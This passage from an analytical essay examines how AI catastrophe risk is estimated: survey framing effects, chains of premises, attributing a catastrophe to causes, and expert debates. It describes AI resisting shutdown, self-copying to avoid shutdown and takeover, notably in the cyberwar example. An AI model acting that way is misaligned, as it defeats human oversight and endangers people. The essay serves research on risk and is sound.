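The researchers' forecasts about automation changed in the opposite direction when the question became more detailed. One group gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. Another group first estimated when machines would be able to replace truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and named a job that would be among the last to be automated. They gave a 50% chance that machines could replace people in every occupation by 2116. Grace and colleagues do not know why the dates are so far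 apart. Respondents may have understood "tasks" and "occupations" differently. Thinking about one job after another may also have reminded people how many things would have to happen first.

### Chains of premises

Yudkowsky calls a similar effect in arguments the "multiple-stage fallacy". Someone lists several stages that must all occur before an event, gives each a moderate probability, and multiplies the probabilities to get a small number. His main example is an August 2015 article by the election forecaster Nate Silver, which listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination. With a 50% chance at each, Trump's overall chance was about 2%. He won the nomination the following year.

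One unexpected outcome can't refute a 2% forecast, but Yudkowsky's explanation is plausible. When people estimate the chance of each stage, they don't fully imagine that the earlier stages have happened. A candidate who has already passed five stages must be stronger than he looked, so he will probably pass the sixth. People are also reluctant to give probabilities such as 98%, and they forget that an event can happen by a route they did not list.

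Small errors compound quickly in a long chain of premises. If each of ten premises has a true probability of 95%, the product is 60%. Someone who cautiously gives each premise 80% will get 11%.

Some of Carlsmith's reviewers noted that his six premises are open to this criticism. The usual reply is that each probability already assumes the earlier premises are true, and that one can add the probability of unlisted routes at the end, as Carlsmith was prepared to do. This accounts for the missing routes, but doesn't correct overly cautious probabilities given to the premises themselves.

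A chain of mostly unlikely premises could have too high a product, because a pull towards 50% lowers the probability of likely premises but raises that of unlikely ones. If people give 50% a weight of 20%, a premise that should get 95% gets 86%, and one that should get 5% gets 14%. Even when a chain lowers an estimate, the result might be more accurate, because the conjunction fallacy makes people overestimate the probability of a detailed story when they judge it as a whole.

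The estimate also depends on whether the steps are written as conditions for catastrophe or for survival. Suppose a catastrophe requires four things to go wrong, each with a 50% chance. The risk is then about 6%. But one could also argue that humanity survives only if four things go right: researchers learn how to align AI, companies use the method, governments stop reckless competitors, and nobody misuses the result. If each has an 80% chance, humanity has a 41% chance of surviving and the risk is 59%. None of these eight probabilities looks extreme, and the same person might accept them all if they read the two arguments at different times.

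Splitting a risk into alternatives joined by OR tends to raise the overall estimate, while splitting it into conditions joined by AND tends to lower it. If one person adds up the risks from 24 sources and another multiplies the probabilities of six premises, part of the difference between their published estimates may come from the format rather than from their beliefs about AI.

### Whether splitting improves accuracy

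Splitting a question could still be worthwhile if it made the final answer more accurate. Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon tested this in 1975 with 151 people and questions with known answers, such as how much film Americans used in a year. Some participants estimated the answer directly, while others estimated its components, which the researchers then combined. The combined estimates were more accurate, especially on subjects that participants knew little about.

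MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) later found that splitting a question helped when the quantity was very large and participants were very uncertain about it, but often made estimates of more ordinary quantities worse. People who already have a good idea of the whole quantity can lose accuracy by building their estimate from several guesses instead.

Ravinder, Kleinmuntz and Dyer (1988) analysed the problem mathematically for probabilities. In their approach, a person estimates the chance of an event under several conditions, then averages the estimates, weighting each by how likely its condition is. Random errors partly cancel out in the average. With two equally likely conditions and independent errors of the same size, the error in the average is about 30% smaller than in either estimate, provided that the weights are right. But averaging does not help if the errors are all in the same direction,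 and estimates for unfamiliar conditions may have larger errors.

The same applies when people multiply estimates. Suppose each of six estimates is typically wrong by a factor of 1.5. If the errors are independent, the product will typically be wrong by a factor of about 2.7. If every estimate is too high by a factor of 1.5, the product will be more than 11 times too high. An optimist or a pessimist about AI could easily err in the same direction on every estimate.

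These findings favour splitting a question when its parts are easier to estimate than the whole. In SaferAI's models of cybercrime, for instance, researchers can check the number of criminal groups against records. They have no such records for the chance that society will correct a misaligned AI in time, so splitting may do less to improve a forecast of AI takeover. Nobody can yet check such a forecast against the right answer, so experiments with film sales are only indirect evidence of whether splitting improves it.

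### Asking both ways

Survey designers can measure how much the format of a question affects the answers. They could randomly assign some respondents to estimate the total probability, others to estimate each pathway, and others to do the same with a shorter or longer list of pathways. If merging three misalignment scenarios into one barely changed the share of the total that respondents gave to misalignment, partition dependence would be a minor concern.

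Comparing people asked for the total with people asked for the parts requires a large sample, because opinions about AI vary so much. If answers varied as much as they did in the AI Impacts survey, each group would need about 1,000 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 3 percentage points. Most surveys of AI safety experts have fewer than 100 respondents. Researchers running surveys this small would learn more by asking each person for both the total and the parts, although people may then adjust their second answer to fit the first.

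Redelmeier and colleagues recommend comparing possibilities at a similar level of detail, instead of comparing one specific possibility with an unnamed "everything else". A survey that describes misalignment in a full paragraph should therefore give misuse, accidents and structural risk a full paragraph each.

The weighted-average model above also suggests a way to remove the pull towards equal shares. Suppose someone's evidence implies that, if an AI catastrophe happens, the chance that misuse caused it is 10%, misalignment 60% and everything else 30%. If they put a 30% weight on equal shares and answer a separate yes-or-no question about each cause, they will say 22%, 57% and 36%, which add up to 115%. Asked about "misuse or misalignment", they will say 64%. Subtracting the 57% for misalignment leaves 7% for misuse, because the pull is the same in both answers and cancels out. The same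 method gives 42% for misalignment and 21% for everything else. Scaling the three results to add up to 100% recovers the original 10%, 60% and 30%. In practice, the pull will vary between questions, so the correction will be less exact.

When the answers still don't fit together, the respondent should try to reconcile them. Suppose someone puts the total at 15%, but gives misalignment a 10% chance of being the actual cause of a catastrophe, misuse 6%, structural risk 5% and accidents 4%. Only one pathway can be recorded as the actual cause, so these figures should add up to 15%, but they add up to 25%. An analyst could shrink them in proportion, but that would assume the total was right. The respondent might instead realize they forgot about structural risk when they gave the total, and raise it to 20%. Or they might have counted an arms race that ends in an AI takeover under two pathways,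 and lower one of them.

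## Overlapping causes and rival causal models

An arms race that ends in an AI takeover may correctly be counted under two pathways. Adding up the pathways' probabilities then requires a rule for choosing which one to count it under. Another problem arises when people reject the list of pathways altogether because they have different ideas of what an AI system is.

### One catastrophe, four labels

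Suppose two rival states are racing to build AI systems for cyberwarfare. One fears falling behind, so it skips months of tests and orders its new system to disable the other's military networks. Its developers do not know that the system learned in training to keep control of every computer it captures. When officers tell the system to stop, it continues, and the emergency shutdown fails because of a programming error. The system spreads to power stations, hospitals and food suppliers around the world, and civilization never recovers.

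The race is a structural cause, the order to attack is misuse, the system's unintended goal is misalignment, and the programming error is an accident. Someone who gives this story a 4% chance still needs a rule for assigning the 4% to these categories.

| Rule | Misuse | Misalignment | Accident | Structural risk | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest cause | 0% | 4% | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| "But for" cause | 4% | 4% | 4% | 4% | 16% |
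| Equal shared credit | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 4% |

The nearest cause is whatever directly produced the harm, in this case the system's pursuit of more computers. But if only human acts count as causes, the nearest cause is the order to attack, which makes this a case of misuse. It would instead be an accident if the system had no goal of its own and mistook civilian networks for military ones.

Under the "but for" rule, a factor is a cause if the catastrophe would not have happened without it. All four factors pass this test, so each gets the full 4%. These figures are the most useful for choosing safeguards, because each is the risk that removing that cause would eliminate. They cannot be added together, because all four describe the same 4%.

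Dividing the probability among the causes makes the figures add up again, but the 1% assigned to each cause does not measure how much any policy would reduce the risk. Halving the probability of any one cause, with the others unchanged, would lower the risk by 2 percentage points.

The "but for" rule also has trouble with backup causes. If the rival state was about to launch an equally unsafe system, cancelling the first state's attack would not have saved anyone. Neither state's order would then be a "but for" cause of the catastrophe, although the race between them would still be one.

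Surveys often use a rule for assigning causes without stating it. The survey by Clarke and colleagues would probably count this story as war, because its definition of misuse covered only catastrophes outside a war. Kauk's study required language models to name a "primary cause", which leaves the choice of rule to the respondent. People who agree on every detail of the story could therefore assign misalignment a probability of 4%, 1% or 0%.

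### Structural pressure as a multiplier

A race between states or companies does harm indirectly, by leading people to test less, hand more decisions to AI and ignore warnings, all of which make other pathways more dangerous. It would be a common cause in a fault tree, and in a list of probabilities it often works better as a multiplier for the other pathways than as a separate entry.

Suppose that without a race, misuse has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, misalignment 5% and accidents 1%, all independent of one another. A race multiplies each by m, so the total becomes:

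P(catastrophe | race) = 1 − (1 − 0.02m) × (1 − 0.05m) × (1 − 0.01m)

The total risk is 7.8% without a race and 22.5% if a race triples each risk. Someone who thinks a race is 50% likely should therefore give an overall probability of about 15.2%.

Every catastrophe in this example involves a culprit or a faulty system, so structural risk, strictly defined, accounts for 0% of the total. Yet preventing the race would remove 7.3 percentage points, almost half of the total, and eliminating misalignment would remove 9.3. These reductions add up to more than the total because the two measures would prevent many of the same catastrophes.

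A colleague with identical beliefs might put the 7.3 points under structural risk and cut the other three entries to match. Their lists would then appear to show a serious disagreement about misalignment. A survey could check whether they really disagree by asking for each pathway's probability with and without a race. This would also capture differences in how a race affects each pathway. A race might triple the danger of misalignment but barely change the danger from terrorists, or even reduce it if the competitors kept their best models secret.

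### Catastrophes without a decisive moment

Structural pressure can also be the main cause of a catastrophe. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes decisive risks from accumulative ones. Decisive risks involve an abrupt event, such as a takeover by superintelligence, that ruins humanity's future. In an accumulative catastrophe, smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until an event it could once have survived causes a permanent collapse.

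Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a story set in 2040. AI-generated propaganda has made rational public debate nearly impossible, automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and surveillance has eroded trust in governments. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, and people no longer believe official information. Governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate, and they drift into war.

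The trigger in this story is a cyberattack, but it explains little by itself. The nearest-cause rule would classify the catastrophe as misuse because of the attack, even though a healthier society might have recovered. The "but for" rule can fail completely. Suppose society collapses once it has suffered five serious disruptions, and it suffers seven. Removing any one would leave six, so none of the seven is a "but for" cause. The rule therefore gives each of them zero probability, although it gave every cause in the cyberwar story the full probability.

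Some definitions of catastrophe exclude such cases. Kasirzadeh quotes Toby Ord, who defines a catastrophe as "a single decisive event rather than any combination of events". Anyone who uses that definition to estimate the risk from AI will leave out a slow decline, however likely they think it is.

Kasirzadeh responds to the objection that past civilizations have collapsed without humanity dying out by arguing that today's societies are much more closely connected, as the spread of COVID-19 and its economic damage showed. That makes a global crisis easier to imagine, but it does not show that the crisis would be permanent. A second objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms, and Kasirzadeh proposes better monitoring and computer simulations to address it. Until someone builds them, any numerical estimate of this pathway's probability will have little basis.

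*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a decline that can happen without a decisive final event. It argues that economies and governments serve people reasonably well because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because these systems depend on human work. About 60% of US national income has gone to labour for more than a century, and even dictators need soldiers, who can refuse orders.

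If AI can do this work better and more cheaply, companies that keep people in charge will lose business to those that don't. States face similar pressure from their rivals. As people lose their economic value, governments have less reason to listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states funded by oil, which can neglect their citizens because they do not depend on taxing them.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that if governments tried to correct the economy by taxing AI companies and giving the money to everyone else, people would depend on the state for their income just when the state had stopped depending on them. At first, people might be rich but have little influence. Eventually, they might be unable to afford land, energy or food.

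This scenario fits most naturally under structural risk, because nobody has to intend the harm and every AI system can do exactly what its owner wants. But Kulveit and colleagues also call an economy or a state "misaligned" when it stops giving people what they want, so a respondent who had read their paper might classify the scenario as misalignment. Clarke's survey includes a scenario that does fit misalignment, in which AI systems pursue easily measured goals, but an observer would find it hard to tell the two scenarios apart.

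Without a decisive moment, a deadline is also hard to apply. Two people could watch the same events until 2100 and disagree about whether humanity had already lost control, or whether the loss was permanent. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as an unintentional risk involving many agents, and traces one route from widespread use of AI to people who have lost their jobs and cannot meet basic needs. A forecaster could at least measure employment and incomes along this route, even without an agreed date for the catastrophe.

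Neither account includes a probability, and both depend on assumptions that a reader might reject. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of the two, points out that such scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI. That assumption looks safer now than it did when the papers appeared. It is much less certain whether people would let their influence slip away while they still had enough of it to object, which is more a political question than a technical one.

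### Tools and agents

In the cases so far, people could agree on what would happen and differ only in how they classify it, but experts may also reject one another's account of what AI is. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning. About two thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers. They rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table shows the five statements that Field uses to describe two opposing views.

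| Statement | Share who agreed | Safety researchers' average | Academics' average | Industry average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| People overstate catastrophic risks from AI | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
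| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

People who agreed with one of the first three statements tended to agree with the other two. Field calls this the view of AI as a controllable tool. The last two statements also went together, and Field calls that the view of AI as an uncontrollable agent.

Field identified these clusters of beliefs from a network of correlations, and they do not divide the respondents into two camps. If 43% thought people overstated the risks and 77% thought researchers should be concerned about them, at least 20% must have thought both. The groups also differed much less about whether advanced AIs would develop drives of their own than about whether people could turn them off, so the crux for many respondents may be whether people could control such AIs.

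Field suggests that unfamiliarity with safety research explains part of the scepticism. Among respondents who knew about scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that people can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. But people who find the danger implausible may have less reason to read about it. Field also had each respondent read one of four short texts, three of them warnings about AI or other powerful technologies, and found no clear change in their views. A short text is a weak test, but the result gives little support to the idea that information alone would persuade the sceptics.

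The sample has other weaknesses. Only about 10% of the people Field emailed replied. The sample included only about ten safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship programme, so their averages could easily be unrepresentative.

The choice of statements matters more for comparing pathways. None of the nine mentions misuse or competition. Expert B, who attributes most of a 20% total to structural risk and misuse, could agree that future AIs will be tools and that people can always turn them off, and would therefore look like a sceptic on Field's questions. One real respondent wrote that the top misconception was that catastrophic risk "stems from rogue AI, and not slow structural harms to society that accumulate".

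People who hold the two views also have trouble answering the same conditional questions. Someone who thinks of AI as a tool may give Carlsmith's premise about power-seeking systems a probability close to zero. The later premises assume that this one is true, so that person may have no considered estimates for them, and any estimates they do give apply to a scenario they think is very unlikely.

### Looking for the root of a disagreement

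Statements on a questionnaire do not show how people reason from one belief to another. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) looked for this reasoning in the first 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, which includes long interviews with many prominent AI researchers and executives. A revised version, dated September 2026, covers episodes up to March 2026.

Two language models separately summarized each guest's views on AI and broke their arguments into premises. A third model compared the results and produced a final version. The models sorted the premises into current facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and values. They also added premises that a speaker seemed to rely on but had not stated.

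The models found 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions about existential risk. They paired each optimistic conclusion with each pessimistic one, except when both came from the same speaker, and classified 7,526 of the 9,182 pairs as contradictory. They then searched these pairs for root disagreements, which would remain even if the two speakers settled everything else.

| Type of premise | Share of root disagreements | Share expected from how often speakers used it |
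|---|---|---|
| Causal claim | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecast | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Current fact | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Value | 11.1% | 16.6% |

Speakers often cited facts but disagreed about them less than one would expect. Koçak and colleagues summarize the main causal dispute as design versus emergence. Optimists tend to see AI as something engineers design and can improve step by step, while pessimists expect unforeseen abilities and failures to emerge. The abstract of an earlier version of *Why They Disagree* attributed the disagreement about existential risk to this causal dispute alone. It had no separate category for forecasts, which account for a quarter of the roots in the current version.

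For example, AI pioneer Yann LeCun thinks people exaggerate the danger, while computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks nobody can control superintelligence permanently. LeCun compares AI to jet engines, which became safer through decades of refinement, and Yampolskiy compares permanently safe AI to a perpetual motion machine. The models found seven disagreements between the two men, four of which depended on whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up. The other two underlying questions were whether good AI systems could stop rogue ones, and whether society's record of finding countermeasures to new technologies applies to a disaster that allows no second attempt.

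The method can compare LeCun's and Yampolskiy's views without requiring them to meet. Its results agree with those of an adversarial collaboration in which people with opposing views debated for months and traced their disagreements largely to differences in worldview. But podcast guests are not a representative sample of experts, and the reasons they give in public may differ from their actual reasons.

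Two doctoral students accepted 196 of 200 model-extracted arguments without reservation, but they checked them against summaries that were also model-written, and they did not check which disagreements were roots. The researchers matched the two sides' causal arguments themselves, so the contrast between design and emergence is partly their interpretation.

The method also compares only optimists with pessimists. Experts A and B would both count as pessimists, so it would never pair them, although they disagree completely about where the danger comes from. Even the comparison between LeCun and Yampolskiy mixes pathways. LeCun's conclusion covers rogue superintelligence, biological weapons and AI-driven persuasion, whereas Yampolskiy's is only about control, so LeCun's claim that language models give little help with biological weapons has no counterpart in Yampolskiy's argument.

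### A map meant for every worldview

A team at AI Safety Camp, a programme of short research projects, tried to build a structure that people with any view of AI could use. Herrington, Hindoian and colleagues, in *We made a map of the doom debate* (2026), present an online tree that divides possible futures at four points:

- AI makes the danger worse, or it does not
- most of the danger comes from a single AI, or from several
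- the single AI has an internal model of the danger it is causing, or it does not
- it expects the danger to occur, or it does not

Users choose the event and the time limit, then enter their own probabilities, which the website combines into a total.

The first split is in effect a rule for what to attribute to AI, based on whether AI adds more danger than it removes. The team repeatedly debated how to define this split.

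Building the tree helped its makers notice that they had assumed a dangerous AI would want to cause harm. The last split drew their attention to powerful, well-intentioned systems that make mistakes, and they now consider such accidents much more likely than before.

To find cruxes, the website swaps one number at a time between two people's trees. In the team's example, one person gives catastrophe a 10% chance in worlds with several dangerous AIs, and the other gives it 15%. Adopting the other's number would raise the first person's total by 2.2 percentage points and lower the second's by 2.4. The effects differ because the second person thinks such worlds are slightly more likely (48% against 44%, to judge from the size of the changes).

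Swapping one number can also move two totals further apart. This happens when the person who is more pessimistic overall is more optimistic on one point and adopts the other person's number for it. Single swaps also miss the effect of changing several numbers together. Suppose a catastrophe requires two conditions. One person gives each condition a 10% probability and another gives each 90%, so their totals are 1% and 81%. If the first person adopts one of the other's numbers, their total rises by 8 points, but adopting both raises it by 80.

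The website includes ready-made trees for well-known people, which an AI generated from their public statements. Herrington and colleagues warn that these people have not endorsed the trees. A crux found by comparing two of these trees is at best a guess about what the two people would say.

Several readers complained that parts of the tree were unrelated to their reasons for worrying. One thought it basically irrelevant whether a superintelligence had a model of the catastrophe, and wanted questions about the speed of AI progress and whether current alignment methods would keep working. Another cared mainly about the difficulty of alignment and the chance of a treaty banning dangerous AI. The team replied that some parts of a shared structure would inevitably be "absolutely meaningless to some people and essential to others".

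A meaningless split does not make the total wrong. If someone thinks that an AI's internal model makes no difference, they can enter the same probability of catastrophe on both sides, and the split cancels out:

q × p + (1 − q) × p = p

Cruxes are harder to find when one belief affects many branches of a probability tree. A person who expects a treaty will enter lower numbers throughout the tree, and a comparison with someone who doesn't will show many small disagreements instead of the single large one about the treaty.

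The tree also does not reliably separate the four pathways. An obedient AI that helps a terrorist design a virus and a misaligned AI that designs one for its own purposes may both expect the resulting deaths, which puts both cases at the same end point. Two people could fill in the tree identically while one is thinking of terrorists and the other of rogue AI. Because the logic of the splits does not depend on any theory of AI, everyone can accept it, but the splits can also miss what people disagree about.

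### Whether there is a right number

If experts cannot agree on a model, the evidence may not support any single probability. *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* calls a probability canonical if all reasonable scientific frameworks would yield roughly the same value from the available evidence. The essay argues that the chance of an AI catastrophe is not canonical, unlike the chance of a large asteroid hitting Earth, where observations of the asteroid's orbit would lead astronomers to similar estimates whatever they believed at first.

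The reason lies in how evidence changes beliefs. In odds form, Bayes' rule is:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is under one causal model than under its rival. Another year without a catastrophe is about as probable if AI is safe as if it will become dangerous only once it is far more capable, so the ratio is close to 1 and people keep roughly the odds they started with. Other news can increase disagreement, as Carlsmith's warning shots might. For example, an AI model that finds many unknown security flaws could alarm one person and reassure another who expects the discovery to prompt regulation.

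Someone unsure which causal model is right can give each one a weight and average their probabilities. In an example from a draft essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *[Draft] The humble cosmologist's P(doom) paradox*, Harriet gives 5% weight to a model in which AI almost certainly kills everyone, 70% to one in which the chance is 1%, and 25% to one in which it is practically zero. Her overall probability is 0.05 × 100% + 0.70 × 1%, or 5.7%.

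Harriet's calculation is sound, and she could use the result to make decisions. But 5 of the 5.7 percentage points come from the model she thinks least likely. If she raised that model's weight to 10% and lowered the safest model's weight by the same amount, her total would rise to 10.7%. If she instead doubled her estimate of the risk under the middle model, it would rise to only 6.4%. Her answer therefore depends mostly on a weight for which she may have little evidence.

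The draft uses an imaginary cosmologist to show how arbitrary such weights can become. He is asked for the chance that our universe is a simulation that someone will shut down, and he wants to answer "I don't know". When pressed, he spreads his belief evenly over 100 powers of ten, from one in 10^100 up to certainty. The average is about one in 230, which is surprisingly high for someone trying to express ignorance. A reader pointed out that the starting weights are at fault. If the cosmologist had used only ten powers of ten, the same formula would have given about one in 23.

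*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* considers the reply that one can average across frameworks, and argues that the weights depend on the framework too. People usually give more weight to simpler explanations, but what seems simple depends on the concepts they start with. An AI takeover may seem the simplest outcome to someone who thinks in terms of goals and deception, but may seem to require many special assumptions to someone who thinks in terms of institutions that adapt to new technology.

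Suppose one model puts the chance of catastrophe at 80% and another puts it at 2%. Someone who gives the first model a weight of 90% has a total of 72%, while someone who gives it 10% has a total of 10%. Averaging the models makes each person's estimate consistent but doesn't bring the two people closer together. Whether they can move closer depends on whether there is evidence that favors one model over the other. Evidence nine times more probable under the 2% model, for example, would lower their totals to 41% and 3%, narrowing the gap from 62 percentage points to 38.

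The essay overstates this point. A year without a catastrophe is weak evidence, but the rival models also have implications that people can check sooner, such as whether abilities appear gradually and whether safety training still works on more capable systems. LeCun and Yampolskiy disagree about such things. This evidence can favour one model over another, especially if both sides say in advance what each result would mean. It would help less with the final steps, such as whether humanity could recover after losing control. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* makes a similar distinction. Researchers can measure when AI models deceive people or how often a safety technique fails, but turning those findings into "15% chance of extinction" takes several more judgments about unprecedented events.

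The essay also argues that any practical test for "permanent loss of potential" will misclassify some futures, because observation can never rule out a later recovery. This is a real problem for gradual disempowerment but matters much less for extinction, and a test that misclassified only very unlikely futures would hardly change the estimate.

One person can reasonably reach a probability by assigning weights to several models, but the final number doesn't show those weights, even when it covers only one pathway. Expert A's 17% for misalignment could come from a single model in which the chance is 17%. It could also come from putting 20% weight on a model in which the chance is 85% and 80% on a model in which AI is a harmless tool. If researchers then showed that the 85% model was wrong, A's estimate would fall to almost zero in the second case but might not change in the first.

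## Whether structured debate narrows the disagreement

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find out why. The central task is to get both sides to say in advance what each result would mean. Each side also has to describe the other's position fairly, and both look for evidence that would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute ran one on AI risk in April and May 2023, after a much larger exercise had done little to narrow the disagreement among forecasters.

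### From a tournament to a smaller debate

The larger exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, had 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, according to Rose Hadshar, who wrote about it with the institute. From June to October 2022, these 169 forecasters went through four stages of forecasting and discussion, with incentives for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For a wider category of AI catastrophes, the figures were 12% and 2.13%.

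Critics suspected that many participants had never heard the case for AI risk made well, so the institute designed a smaller and more intensive debate. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes it in detail. A journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, appeared in *Risk Analysis* in December 2025.

The institute recruited 11 "skeptics", nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. It also recruited 11 "concerned" participants, whom it expected to put the chance of an AI catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended many of the concerned participants. For eight weeks the two groups argued on a private forum and in about 35 moderated video calls. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent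 31.

The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant extinction, or a collapse lasting at least a million years in which fewer than a million people were alive or the world economy produced less than $1 trillion a year. A permanent dictatorship over billions of people would not count. AI would be the cause if more than 80% of a panel of researchers believed that the catastrophe would not have happened without AI developed after 2022. A nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could therefore qualify.

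| Chance of an AI existential catastrophe by 2100 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Median skeptic | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Median concerned participant | 25% | 20% |

The debate does not account for all of this small movement. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six cited how governments and the public were reacting to AI that spring, just after the release of GPT-4. Another had shifted some probability from extinction to an AI takeover that people survive, which the question did not count. One skeptic doubled their forecast simply because most other people's were higher.

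People who take part in adversarial collaborations often keep their views. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in one, and about 34% reported a change in beliefs, 24% reported none and 41% said it was complicated. Some of these scholars had run new experiments together, while the AI forecasters mostly exchanged arguments and so had less reason to change their views.

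### Whether they understood each other

At the end, participants wrote down the best three arguments for each side. The skeptics argued that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out by 2100, that killing everyone is hard, and that theories without real examples deserve little weight. The concerned group attributed nearly the same arguments to the skeptics. The skeptics could also explain why the concerned group was worried, which was that AI was improving quickly, nobody knew how to align it, and companies had reasons to be careless. Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that misunderstanding was probably not the main reason the groups disagreed.

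The concerned group's own list began with the argument that humanity's survival requires many things to go right. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study noticed that the skeptics' version of the list left this out. During the debate, one concerned participant had said that skeptics tended to multiply the probabilities of the steps towards extinction, while the concerned group tended to multiply those of the steps towards safety. That choice alone can turn a low estimate into a high one, so the skeptics may have overlooked a difference in method as well as an argument.

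The two groups also disagreed about what counts as good evidence. Both accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The skeptics thought it was the claim that a species hundreds of thousands of years old would die out within decades, while the concerned group thought it was the claim that people would go on living safely beside something more intelligent than themselves.

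Another commenter suggested that the concerned group might rely on long theoretical arguments because they had to explain why the future would differ from the past, while skeptics could point to the past. Someone replied that this was true but did not help the concerned side, because long arguments about the future are usually wrong and this one had failed to persuade people chosen for their forecasting record. That is a reason for the concerned group to be less confident, though Carlsmith's doubt about how much short-term records should count also applies.

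### Where the skeptics were more worried

Near the end of the project, a participant suggested asking about a wider range of outcomes. The table shows the median forecasts for six of them. "Very low well-being" means that people in the median country rate their lives below 4 out of 10.

| Outcome by 2100 | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| AI intentionally causes extinction | 12% | 0.02% |
| AI causes extinction without any person or AI intending it | 3% | 0.01% |
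| People intentionally use AI to cause extinction | 0.5% | 0.03% |
| AI, or people using it, cuts the population by more than half, without extinction | 5% | 1% |
| Very low well-being, mainly because people use AI to do great harm | 2% | 4% |
| Very low well-being, mainly because of AI without human direction | 1% | 2.5% |

The first three rows add up to 15.5% for the concerned group and 0.06% for the skeptics. Misuse makes up about 3% of the concerned group's total and half of the skeptics'. These are medians of separate questions, so the shares may not match any individual's views, and the skeptics' figures are so small that rounding affects them. Still, the groups differ by a factor of several hundred on extinction that an AI causes intentionally, and by a factor of less than 20 on extinction through misuse.

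The skeptics gave higher probabilities than the concerned participants to the two outcomes with very low well-being. For the outcome involving human misuse, such as a global surveillance state, the median skeptic's probability was twice the median concerned participant's. The headline figures of 0.12% and 20% don't show this, because the definition of existential catastrophe excludes most such futures.

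The institute then asked about all six outcomes together, over a much longer period.

| When one of the six outcomes occurs | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not in the next 1,000 years | 60% | 70% |

In the last row, the concerned group gave a 40% chance of at least one of these outcomes within a thousand years, and the skeptics gave 30%. (The skeptics' first three medians add up to almost 40%, another case of inconsistent medians.) So the groups largely agreed that AI could eventually go very badly, but disagreed about when.

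The skeptics and the concerned participants gave similar forecasts of AI capability. The median skeptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant areas of thinking, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But their median estimates of the year by which AI would have replaced humans as the main force shaping the future were far apart, at 2045 for the concerned group and 2450 for the skeptics. Some skeptics expected AI to remain a tool, much like the people in one of Field's two clusters. Others expected robots to lag behind, or thought that a few important tasks would still need people.

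The near-agreement over a thousand years deserves caution, because nobody has a record of accurate forecasts over even one century, and participants on both sides stressed how speculative their answers were. Whether the danger comes in 2045 or 2450 also matters a great deal to people alive today. One skeptic, called Blake in the study, nevertheless thought the difference between a 1% and a 25% chance that AI would kill 60% of humanity mattered little to policy, writing that either was "too damn high".

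### Measuring what an answer is worth

The main purpose of the debate was to find cruxes that would resolve by 2030. Participants and moderators came up with about 250 ideas, and the institute turned the most promising into forecasting questions. For each question, participants gave the probability of a "yes" and the probability of an AI catastrophe if the answer was "yes". The probability of catastrophe after a "no" follows from these two numbers and the participant's overall estimate.

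Rosenberg and colleagues ranked the questions with two measures. The value of information is how much a person expects an answer to change their own estimate. It uses a standard measure of the distance between a new probability p and an old probability q:

D(p, q) = p × log(p / q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p) / (1 − q))

If C is a "yes" and U is an AI catastrophe, then:

value of information = P(C) × D(P(U | C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U | not C), P(U))

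In the report's example, Alice puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will learn to copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030. Her estimate of the risk would rise to 28% if this happened and fall to 15.7% if it did not. Using base-10 logarithms, the value of information from learning the answer is 0.0045. Learning for certain whether the catastrophe would happen would have a value of 0.217, so the question gives her about 2% of the most she could learn.

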